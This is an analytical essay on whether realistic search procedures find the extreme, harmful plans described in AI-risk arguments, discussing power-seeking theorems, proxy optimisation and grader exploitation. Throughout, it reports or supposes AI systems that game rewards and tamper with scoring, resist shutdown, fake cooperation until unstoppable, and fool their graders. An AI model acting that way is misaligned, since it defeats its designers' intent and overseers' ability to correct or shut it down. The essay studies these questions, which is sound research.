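# Do realistic search procedures find the extreme plans that AI risk arguments describe?

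## What the risk arguments say a search will find

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern optimisation, in which a computer system searches possible actions, designs or plans for one that scores well on some measure. The fear is that people will give a very capable system a slightly wrong measure, and that the system will find a plan that scores extremely well but has terrible consequences. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a future system to cure cancer as fast as it can. Within hours it has read the whole biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because running the trials on everybody is the fastest way to a cure. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the passage in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*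 (2026) and argues that the failures researchers have actually seen fall far short of supporting it.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, had already named this kind of failure *perverse instantiation* in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its programmers never intended. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, retells one of Bostrom's examples. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin because that takes less work. If the programmers add a rule against interfering directly with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions much older versions of the idea in stories about genies and King Midas.

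Bostrom thinks such a clever system might understand what its programmers meant but would have no reason to act on it, because its goal is to make people smile, not to do what they meant. It might use that understanding only to pretend to cooperate until nobody could stop it.

That exchange is about the system's goal. Whether the system would ever find the plan is a separate question that depends on how it searches.

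### How a machine searches

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, uses a cleaning robot to show how a machine's target can differ from what its designer wants. The designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. The robot scores higher when less clutter is visible, so it might hide things under tables or in the wrong cabinets.

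A search's *objective* is the quantity it is designed to increase, here the score for low visible clutter. A *proxy* is an objective that stands in for what the designers want but can differ from it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly once AI leaves the laboratory. If he is right, nearly every objective in real use is a proxy.

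A *search procedure* is any process that generates candidates and keeps the ones that score better. Suppose the robot's candidates are cleaning routines of twenty actions, with ten possible actions at each step, giving 10²⁰ routines. An *exhaustive search* scores them all, which guarantees that it finds the highest-scoring one, the *argmax*. At a billion routines a second, this would take about three thousand years. Real problems are far bigger. Russell puts the number of positions in Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and a program that plays it well examines almost none of them.

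*Local search* needs much less computation. It starts from one routine, changes a single action, and keeps the change if the score improves. Each routine has only 180 such neighbours. But local search can miss a better routine that differs by several actions. Suppose the robot's score comes from a ceiling camera. Pushing a sock under the sofa instead of carrying it to the basket saves time and changes only one action in an ordinary routine, so local search will probably find it. Unscrewing the camera might take six actions in the right order, and the first five don't raise the score because the socks are still on the floor. A search that accepts only improvements rejects the first of these actions, so it never finds the full sequence.

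Local search can still reach a distant plan if a path of small steps leads there and each step scores better than the one before. Dharna and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. They quote David Silver, one of the researchers behind its predecessor AlphaGo, who describes the process as stacking millions of "micro discoveries". Over 40 days of training, the program rediscovered corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own.

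Reinforcement learning is search by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely next time. Evolutionary search scores a population of a few hundred routines, discards the worst, and replaces them with randomly altered copies of the best. Both methods usually run during training, when they search over possible controllers for the robot. The trained robot may then search over plans for the day.

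A search's *starting distribution* is the range of candidates the searcher is likely to propose before any optimisation. If the robot first learned by copying recordings of human cleaners, nearly all its early routines will put socks in baskets and almost none will involve a screwdriver. A language model likewise starts from patterns it learned from human text. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search moves the output away from that start and towards high scores. Taking the best of a million routines applies much more of it than taking the better of two.

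### Four conditions for an extreme plan

A machine will carry out an extreme plan only if all of these hold:

1. The plan exists among the candidates. A robot that cannot grip a screwdriver has no routine for unscrewing the camera.
2. The plan scores higher than ordinary plans.
3. The search can reach it, from where it starts and with the computing time it has.
4. The search keeps it. A later check, a competing objective or a person looking over the results could still throw it out.

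All but the last of these appear in a semi-formal definition in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Call the objective U and the designer's real standard of goodness V. The designer considers some set of policies and finds that π₁ has the highest expected U among them. Since π₁ is also good by the standard V, the designer concludes that a machine that maximises U will be a fine thing to build. But the machine searches a different set, which contains an attainable policy π₀ that the designer never thought of, with

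E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the average score to expect from following policy π. If π₀ does little for V, or damages it, the designer is in trouble.

The definition deals with search only through the word "attainable", and it gives no test for what is attainable. It does allow the answer to change over time, since π₀ may be outside the machine's options during development and become available after a later gain in capability. For example, a year of good behaviour from a robot with a weak gripper is poor evidence of how the same robot would behave with a strong one.

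Arguments for AI risk rely on some of the four conditions much more than others. The boldest version assumes that the search finds the best-scoring plan. *Edge instantiation*, an article about a hypothesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, places the maximum of most objectives people might write down at a "weird extreme". Bill Hibbard once suggested using pictures of smiling people to train AIs to make humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that the highest-scoring plan would fill all reachable space with molecule-sized smiley faces, because more faces fit if they are smaller. It is hard to dispute that the maximum lies there, but a machine would choose that plan only if its search found it. The article's support for this is mainly that advanced agents search larger spaces than people do, and a larger search can still fall far short of an exhaustive one.

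The article argues that designers can't rule out extreme plans just by asking for less than the maximum. Its example is an agent whose job is to fill a cauldron, where four buckets of water earn full marks and more water earns nothing extra. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which floods the workshop. An agent that accepts any plan above 99.9% is no safer on this account, because the flooding plan also qualifies and a single maximising step somewhere in the agent's reasoning could select it. These arguments show that a modest target doesn't rule out the flood. They do much less to show that a search which stops at the first good-enough plan would get as far as self-replicating helpers, when carrying four buckets is a much easier plan to find.

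Another version of the argument doesn't assume that a search finds the highest-scoring plan. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that most plans capable of achieving a very hard technological goal are dangerous. A search that finds any plan that works would therefore probably find a dangerous one. This argument depends on how many of the successful plans are dangerous and on whether a real search samples them at all evenly.

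Russell's own general argument is about proxies that fail when a search optimises them too hard. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system that optimises over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He writes that the remaining variables will often end up at extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, the result may be highly undesirable. In the robot's house, the variables might include visible clutter, broken crockery and the time the owner spends hunting for keys, with only visible clutter affecting the score. Because the objective doesn't penalise broken crockery, the search will accept any number of broken plates if that leaves one fewer sock in view.

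*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that Russell's claim is likely to hold when optimisation drives the scored variables to values they would not "naturally" take. The post is less confident that the claim holds when those variables need only reach plausible values. A robot that must make the house as tidy as a normal home has many ordinary ways to do it. A robot that must keep visible clutter at zero at all times has few, and one is to lock the family out. On this view, the danger is a matter of degree, which makes it easier to test by experiment than a claim about the argmax. Researchers can increase the optimisation pressure and look for the point where the score keeps rising but the outcome they wanted starts to get worse.

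These arguments contain little about whether the search would keep the plan. In a small demonstration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked if it would consider giving all living humans tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. In search terms, the model did not include the plan in its first proposals and rejected it when Thorstad suggested it.

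This is decent evidence about one model's starting distribution but weak evidence about search under pressure, since no training process was rewarding the model for speed and it lost nothing by refusing in conversation. Bostrom would add that a system can pretend to behave well. Danaher remarks that this reply has significant epistemic drawbacks. He is right, because if good behaviour may always be pretence, it is hard to say what behaviour would be reassuring.

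### Four grades of extremity

*Reward hacking* means obtaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The term covers everything from a silly trick in a video game to Russell's tumours, so it gives little indication of how bad a finding is. The four grades below were devised for this report to compare findings, and are not a standard scale in the field.

- Grade 1 is a *scoring exploit*: a high score through behaviour that the task's rules allow but its designers did not want. DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a boat in the computer game Coast Runners that speeds around a marina collecting green blocks and never completes the course.
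- Grade 2 is *tampering*: changing the test, the score or the environment instead of doing the task. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.
- Grade 3 is *boundary crossing*: using systems, access or people outside what the task was meant to include. The cleaning robot would be doing this if it used the household wifi to open a neighbour's garage and stored the clutter there.
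- Grade 4 is a *catastrophic plan*, one that does very large and lasting harm, such as disempowering humanity. Russell's cancer system belongs here.

The boat and the tomato agent are real programs. The garage is invented, and the cancer system is a thought experiment.

The grading does not depend on how surprising a plan is. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Silver recalls that some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move has no grade because it was legal and helped to win the game, which is what the designers wanted.

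In both the boat and tumour examples, a search exploits a gap between the proxy and what the designers wanted, but the boat's exploit was easy to find. Circling for blocks is close to ordinary play, the program could try it repeatedly without harm, and every extra block earned reward. A plan to infect all of humanity would take a long series of steps that earn no reward until the end, and people would resist it. A program also couldn't rehearse it in training. A very capable planner might not need rehearsal, because it could work out the consequences of actions it had never tried. The boat program was not such a planner, so its behaviour doesn't show what one would do. It does show that designers can easily write an objective that some unwanted behaviour satisfies better than the wanted one, and that ordinary search finds such behaviour when it is close to what the search already tries.

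Thorstad's objection concerns motive more than reach. He points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but far from disastrous. To cause disaster, a system must care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it accepts disempowerment. He adds that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Theorems on power-seeking are meant to close this gap formally, but he disputes those as well. His disagreement with Russell is about what the objective contains. If it is one narrow quantity, nothing in it counts against the tumours. If a system has absorbed many human concerns along with its task, a scoring exploit shows that one concern was missing or too weak, and the others may still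 restrain the system.

Finding only scoring exploits would not refute the risk arguments either. According to *Edge instantiation*, the problem is much less severe in weaker agents, and patches that seem to cure it there will fail in advanced ones. That may be true, but it means that good behaviour in weak systems can hardly count against the hypothesis. Experiments can tell us more about intermediate cases, by measuring whether stronger search turns scoring exploits into tampering or boundary crossing, and how much search that takes.

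## What the theorems assume about the chooser

The power-seeking theorems that Thorstad disputes formalise *instrumental convergence*: some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. If the idea is right, even an ordinary objective could lead a machine to resist its owners, because the machine can't pursue that objective once it is switched off. The theorems are exact, but each relies on a model of how the machine chooses, and these models assume a good deal of searching.

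### A perfect optimiser

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the result that most of the others build on. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy fixes an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other. The agent starts with an optimal policy, as if an exhaustive search had already found it.

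Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, take many possible reward functions, work out the most reward an optimal agent could collect from s under each, and average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best achievable total and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

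Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in an unusual sense. They take one reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffled versions favour each action. Their theorems give conditions under which at least as many versions favour one action as favour another, whatever reward function the shuffling starts from. They don't estimate how likely designers are to pick any particular objective.

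A robot can turn left to a crate of cherries, or right to a crate of apples and a crate of bananas, and it will take one fruit. The fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders. Cherries are worth the most in two of these orders, so a robot that maximises value turns left in those two and right in the other four. The same happens with any three different values. For every order in which cherries are worth the most, swapping the values of cherries and apples gives an order in which apples are, and swapping those of cherries and bananas gives one in which bananas are. The robot turns right in two thirds of the orders because two of the three fruits are there.

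The choice could instead be between shutdown on the left and everything the robot could do while running on the right. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die at once or go on to reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, most shuffled objectives make it optimal to avoid the immediate death. They draw the same conclusion about shutdown when it is a state the agent cannot leave.

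Even this agent doesn't always seek power. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which going north gives the agent more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), yet north is the best move for only a third of random reward functions.

An appendix to the paper gives an example in which the result depends on perfect search. From the start, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand one. On the left the agent can reach two end states, with half the actions leading to each. On the right it can reach three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). By the formal measure the right has more power, because an optimal agent knows the two rare actions. An agent that learns by trying things at random would almost certainly never find them, which leaves it only one end state on the right. Turner and colleagues define a second version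 of power for such an agent, based on the best policy it knows about. By that version the agent gains power by going left, whereas an optimal agent gains power by going right.

### Choosers that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the shuffling argument never needed a perfect optimiser. It needs a chooser that somebody could redirect. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if one fixed reshuffling of its settings turns every case in which it favours A into a case in which it favours B. Write f(A | θ) for the chance that the procedure picks something in A when its settings are θ. There must be a reshuffling φ such that, for every θ,

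f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

The settings are usually the values that the objective assigns to outcomes. Suppose n different reshufflings each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. If staying alive offers 500 times as many options as dying, then at least 500 times as many shuffled objectives favour staying alive as favour dying.

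The fruit robot example shows how little rationality this requires. The table gives the robot's chance of turning right, towards the apples and bananas, under five rules. Each column covers two of the six orderings.

| Rule | Cherries worth 10 | Cherries worth 5 | Cherries worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most valuable fruit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose noisily, with valuable fruit likelier | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
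| Draw twice at random and keep the better fruit | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Take any fruit worth at least 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Copy a person who picks cherries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy chooser picks each fruit with probability proportional to e raised to its value. Like the maximiser and the robot that draws twice, it favours the right in four orderings out of six. The fourth rule, a *satisficer* that takes anything good enough, favours the right in only two orderings and is equally likely to turn either way in the other four. (In the caption to a similar set of figures, Turner and Tadepalli claim two thirds for every rule, but their own numbers for the satisficer don't support this.) The theorem still holds, because the satisficer never favours the left and turns right two thirds of the time on average over all six orderings.

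The first four rules depend on how much each fruit is worth and not on which fruit it is, so if someone swaps the values of cherries and apples, their chances of being chosen swap too. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for every rule that depends only on the expected value of the options, including one that always picks the worst. Asking a machine for less than the maximum therefore doesn't remove the tendency.

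The theorems don't apply to imitation because the copying robot's choice depends on what the person did, so changing the value of cherries doesn't change its choice. One could treat the demonstrations as the setting and shuffle those instead, but that would require recordings of people behaving in all the shuffled ways, and for most kinds of behaviour no such people exist.

The third rule, taking the best of several samples, is a common way to use a language model. Turner and Tadepalli's version draws evenly from all the outcomes, and their result for quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options, also assumes an even spread. A real sampler draws from its starting distribution, which may be uneven. Suppose the robot learned from people who love cherries, and it proposes cherries 98% of the time, apples 1% and bananas 1%. If it draws twice, both draws are cherries 96%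 of the time, so it usually turns left even when cherries are worthless. It needs 69 draws before it favours the right in four of the six orderings. A biased sampler can therefore become retargetable under enough optimisation pressure, but the amount needed depends on how rare the other outcomes were at the start. It could be very large for a plan that a model would propose once in a billion tries.

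### Random actions and random outcomes

Under every rule in the table, the robot chooses an outcome and then gets it. This is harmless with crates of fruit, but in most settings getting the outcome is the hard part. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Similarly, a Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost, but one who picks a random final screen and plays to reach it will usually have to survive for a long time, since most final screens come late in the game.

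The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of traps and treasure in which rewards are rare. The question is whether a player will be outside the first room after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. A player that picks a reachable screen at random and then follows a policy that reaches it will probably leave the room, whatever its settings. A player that maximises the value of the final screen will leave under the great majority of shuffled objectives.

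With five possible actions at each step, there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 steps. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that nobody runs the exhaustive search that would find the best one. A satisficer has the same problem. It accepts any screen that is good enough, but it picks among all such screens with equal probability, so it must know how to reach each of them. Replacing optimality with retargetability greatly weakens what the theorems require of the choice between candidates, but producing the candidates remains as demanding as before.

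Turner and Tadepalli apply their criterion to real training by treating the reward function as the setting and where the trained policy ends up as the outcome. Training is retargetable if shuffling the rewards would produce policies that end up somewhere else. They prove this for a simple learner that tries five opening moves, learns the reward for each and settles on the best, because with enough trials it has almost certainly tried them all. In the full game, retargetability depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any reward for collecting items, so changing those rewards can't retarget it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will fetch a sword instead of staying with a key if someone swaps the rewards for the two items.

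From this they predicted that training an agent to do a task in 2022 would not yet be dangerous in this way, because agents of the time could not learn anything as complex as staying switched on against their designers' wishes. They expected this safety to be temporary, because training algorithms improve partly by becoming more retargetable, meaning that people can point them at more kinds of outcome. I find retargetability the most useful part of the theory for judging real systems, since it turns a claim about ideal agents into something researchers can measure by changing the reward and seeing how much the behaviour changes.

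However, the reward function is only an input to training. Turner and Tadepalli concede that although rewards shape a network's behaviour during training, the finished policy may not pursue reward in new situations. They also say it is speculative that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study trained agents and reach the conclusion in their title, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Thorstad groups this paper with the results built on Turner and colleagues' model.

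In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went much further than the papers. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. The AI he describes has superhuman competence and prepares for every attempt to shut it down. He assumes that it can search well enough to do this, which the theorems don't establish.

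### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much instrumental convergence helps predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals are unknown. His agents maximise expected utility, and he draws their goals at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. One position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes).

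He tries four definitions of "wider". Under the most demanding one, the stronger position extends the weaker one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent then chooses the stronger position with probability 1, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Under the other three, the agent is only more likely than not to choose the stronger position, or at least as likely to choose it as the weaker one.

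No definition can rank every pair of options and still predict the choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other path lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, with the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with all the others takes the first path, because it is then certain to be happy. An agent that wants only one outcome takes the second, because a chance of 1 in 4 beats 1 in 9. Assuming only that the chooser is retargetable, rather than a maximiser, doesn't help, because retargetable choosers include maximisers, for which the ranking already fails.

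Tarsney's exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in his model would find that tempting unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to get it. His result is therefore most informative about agents with a good chance of total control, and much less informative about a world where even the most powerful agents can't hope for it. But an agent with a good chance of total control has already found a way to get it, so the model assumes that the hardest part of the search is done. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals will be anything like random. Power in his sense also doesn't have to leave anyone else worse off. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

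Thorstad's analysis separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last of these, and Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support it. He expects many of his points to apply to the later theorems too, but he doesn't work through those cases. Some of his points are weaker against retargetability.

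Thorstad first objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do for a harmless purpose such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Retargetability leaves the same gap. A retargetable chooser tends towards the larger set of outcomes, but someone still has to show that the outcomes that require disempowering humanity make up that set. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

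Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled objectives favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The objection works against any version of the theorem that counts states, including the one for satisficers. But in part of Turner and Tadepalli's Montezuma's Revenge analysis, the reward depends on which of four kinds of item the player holds, and shuffling it swaps the values of, say, keys and swords. Adding empty rooms would not change that count. The conclusion then depends on the list of features, and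 someone has to justify that list for a real system.

Thorstad's last objection is the most serious. Shuffling an agent's values describes other possible agents, and it may reveal little about the actual one. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values doesn't show that he nearly became a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible versions of him who commit crimes without making him more dangerous. Retargetability gives a partial answer, because designers can train the same system on a different objective and see what it does. But the theorem still counts every shuffled objective once, and designers don't choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues admit that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.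 Until someone can show which goals training tends to produce, a count of shuffled objectives doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power.

### Proxies that leave something out

Another theorem, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), keeps the objective fixed and makes precise Russell's point about the variables the objective leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth restates the theorem, criticises one of its companion results and offers a repair.

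Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of n quantities that people value, each with a floor below which it can't fall. Resources are limited, so more of one quantity eventually means less of another. The proxy rises with k of the quantities and doesn't depend on the rest. They prove that if a search converges on a state that maximises the proxy, every quantity left out of the proxy ends up at its floor.

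The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the search has reached the proxy's maximum while an ignored quantity is still above its floor. Lowering that quantity slightly would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. Spending those resources on a quantity that the proxy counts would then raise the proxy, so the search had not reached the maximum.

Neth gives an example with two quantities, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best available state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to happiness of about 4.25 and zero beauty. If the world starts with both at 3, maximising the proxy lowers its true value from 6 to about 4.25.

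If the search reduces beauty only when that is necessary to raise happiness, the net loss in true value comes late. Happiness can rise from 3 to 4 while beauty falls to 2, which leaves true value at 6, where it began. The proxy is then at 94% of its maximum, and the whole net loss comes from the last quarter-point of happiness.

To show that true value eventually falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, it requires that, for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach that level are bounded in every direction. Neth makes two criticisms. First, the result guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising happiness raises true value from 4 to 4.25, because beauty has so little room to fall. Second, the condition rules out any measure of value with a lower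 limit, although proxies can plainly fail with such measures.

He then repairs the argument by adding a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds if some quantity the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and driving it to that minimum would leave the world worse off than now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy must then end in a worse state than the starting one. The condition is plausible for many things people value, such as clean air. It also makes the argument depend mostly on a judgement about whether a particular proxy leaves out anything that important.

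Neth stresses that these results concern the long run and don't establish how fast the harm arrives. One remedy he considers is to stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. For this to work, people would have to notice the decline, and the system would have to let them switch it off. He mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but thinks it's unclear how much of this is role-play.

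The theorem requires a search that reaches the maximum, but the search doesn't have to be exhaustive. The trade in the proof can be arbitrarily small, and it is available wherever an ignored quantity is above its floor. A local search that can make such trades will therefore never get stuck before beauty reaches its floor. By contrast, the cleaning robot needed six steps to unscrew the camera, and the first five earned nothing. The model assumes that a search can always trade a little of one quantity for a little of another, but real systems can do this only for some quantities. A cleaning robot can easily trade a few more broken plates for a slightly tidier room, but it has no small, rewarded step that begins to disempower its owner.

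## The dispute over whether capable agents would search all plans

A planner that can predict consequences doesn't need a reward at every step, so what it finds depends on which plans it considers.

### A plan drawn at random

In his essay for MIRI, Bensinger begins by imagining a plan that no agent chose. It is drawn at random, weighted by length, from everything that could be written in an existing formal language. All anyone knows about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed). He thinks pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

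He argues that a task that hard requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to work if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes anything that might interfere. People are both a resource, because their bodies are made of useful atoms, and a possible threat, because they could build a rival AI. On this account the danger comes from the task itself, so the plan doesn't have to come from an agent that hates people, or from any agent at all.

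Weighting plans by length can make takeover plans much less likely to be drawn. If plans are strings of bits and each extra bit halves a plan's chance of coming up, then adding 20 bits to a plan for seizing the world's resources makes it about a million times less likely. Knowing that the drawn plan works wouldn't make up the difference. If the short version had a 1% chance of success and the takeover version was certain to succeed, that knowledge would favour the takeover by a factor of 100, which seven extra bits would cancel. Lethal plans could still be more likely overall if there were enough of them, since a plan that first takes control of everything can work with many variations in its later steps. Showing this would require a count, which Bensinger doesn't attempt.

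The more common objection is that real plans don't come from this distribution. Bensinger claims that machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. Critics answer that a language model learns from human writing, so its plans start out close to the ones people make. They add that any training process can be described as random sampling under some weighting. Calling the plans random therefore tells us little unless we know the weighting and how it differs from the one behind human plans.

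Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither of his two comparisons approximates machine learning particularly well. On imitation, he argues that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. If a system trained on human text ever became able to design whole-brain emulation, he would expect the system to work in some alien way.

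How much a human-like starting distribution protects against lethal plans depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's plans for a goal succeed by ordinary means once in a million tries and by a lethal takeover once in a trillion. If a search keeps only the plans that work, about one in a million of those is lethal. If the goal were so hard that ordinary plans succeeded only once in a quadrillion tries, while takeovers still succeeded once in a trillion, 99.9% of the plans the search returned would be lethal, although it would need about a trillion tries to find any. The critics are right that Bensinger can't get from a count of plans to a probability of disaster. But their reply is most reassuring for work that people already nearly know how to do, and Bensinger deliberately chose an example that isn't that kind of work.

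### An agent that tries to fool its grader

Although his own forecasts were bleak, Turner argued in 2022 that one familiar route to disaster comes from a bad way of designing agents. In that design, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* rates them, for example by estimating how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor is designed only to get high ratings, it will look for any plan the grader rates highly, whether or not it would produce diamonds, including plans that exploit the grader's mistakes.

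Searching more widely makes this worse through an effect called the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose every plan is equally good, but the grader's ratings contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of three plans is overrated by about 0.8 on average, the best of a thousand by about 3.2, and the best of a million by about 4.9. A designer might tolerate errors that grow this slowly, but a real grader may also make a few enormous errors, such as rating a bizarre plan at ten million. An exhaustive search is certain to find that plan, which someone comparing only three plans would almost never encounter.

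Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares only about his mother's evaluation of how hard he works. They behave alike when young. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that being near the teacher improves her opinion of him, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover a sequence of scribbles on a blackboard that makes his model of his mother return an absurdly high rating. The first child never looks for such scribbles because making them isn't hard work.

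Turner thinks the problem is no smaller for simple goals such as petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses, which he takes as a sign that it comes from the design rather than from the complexity of human values. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He advised against building agents that want high ratings, and against treating a search over all plans as the ideal that real agents approximate. An agent that wants diamonds and understands its own weaknesses can foresee that searching every plan would turn up one that fools it, so it would choose some other way to think.

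Several critics replied that planning is useful, so people will build it into AI systems or the systems will learn it themselves, and somebody has to make it safe. Turner answered that he had nothing against planning. A person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grade, but he isn't trying to find whatever plan would get the highest grade. Turner also said that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and that a child with bad values would still kill you.

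The dispute also covered how strictly an agent maximises. One critic of the traditional risk arguments pointed out that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that a strict maximiser would mostly be selecting noise. Practical planners often follow a softer rule, as the noisy fruit-picking robot does, choosing better options more often but not always. The reply was that softening the rule changes little when one option scores far higher. An agent using the robot's rule to choose between shutting down and staying on will shut down 27% of the time if staying on is worth one unit more, but only about twice in a billion choices if it is worth 20 units more.

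Turner's argument still applies if the agent picks the plan it rates highest among those it considers. When a critic asked whether his agent would still be maximising over those plans, he said that he himself usually considers at most three. Most of the selection happens earlier, through the habits of thought that bring those three to mind. Sampling an answer from a language model differs in a similar way from searching for the most probable one. Another participant in the debate expected that sampling an essay in praise of a company would give readable prose, while a search for the single most probable text might return the word "good" hundreds of times. Researchers had already made similar comparisons with translation programs.

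Critics also argued that if one company's AI holds back and another's maximises as hard as it can, the second may win. Turner thought the second would be at a disadvantage, because an agent that searches every plan must also spend effort protecting its judgement from plans that might fool it. It would do better to avoid searching where such plans are likely. This is a good answer about exhaustive search, which is infeasible anyway, but a weaker one about a rival that searches a thousand times harder among sensible plans. That rival may well find better plans before it finds one that fools it.

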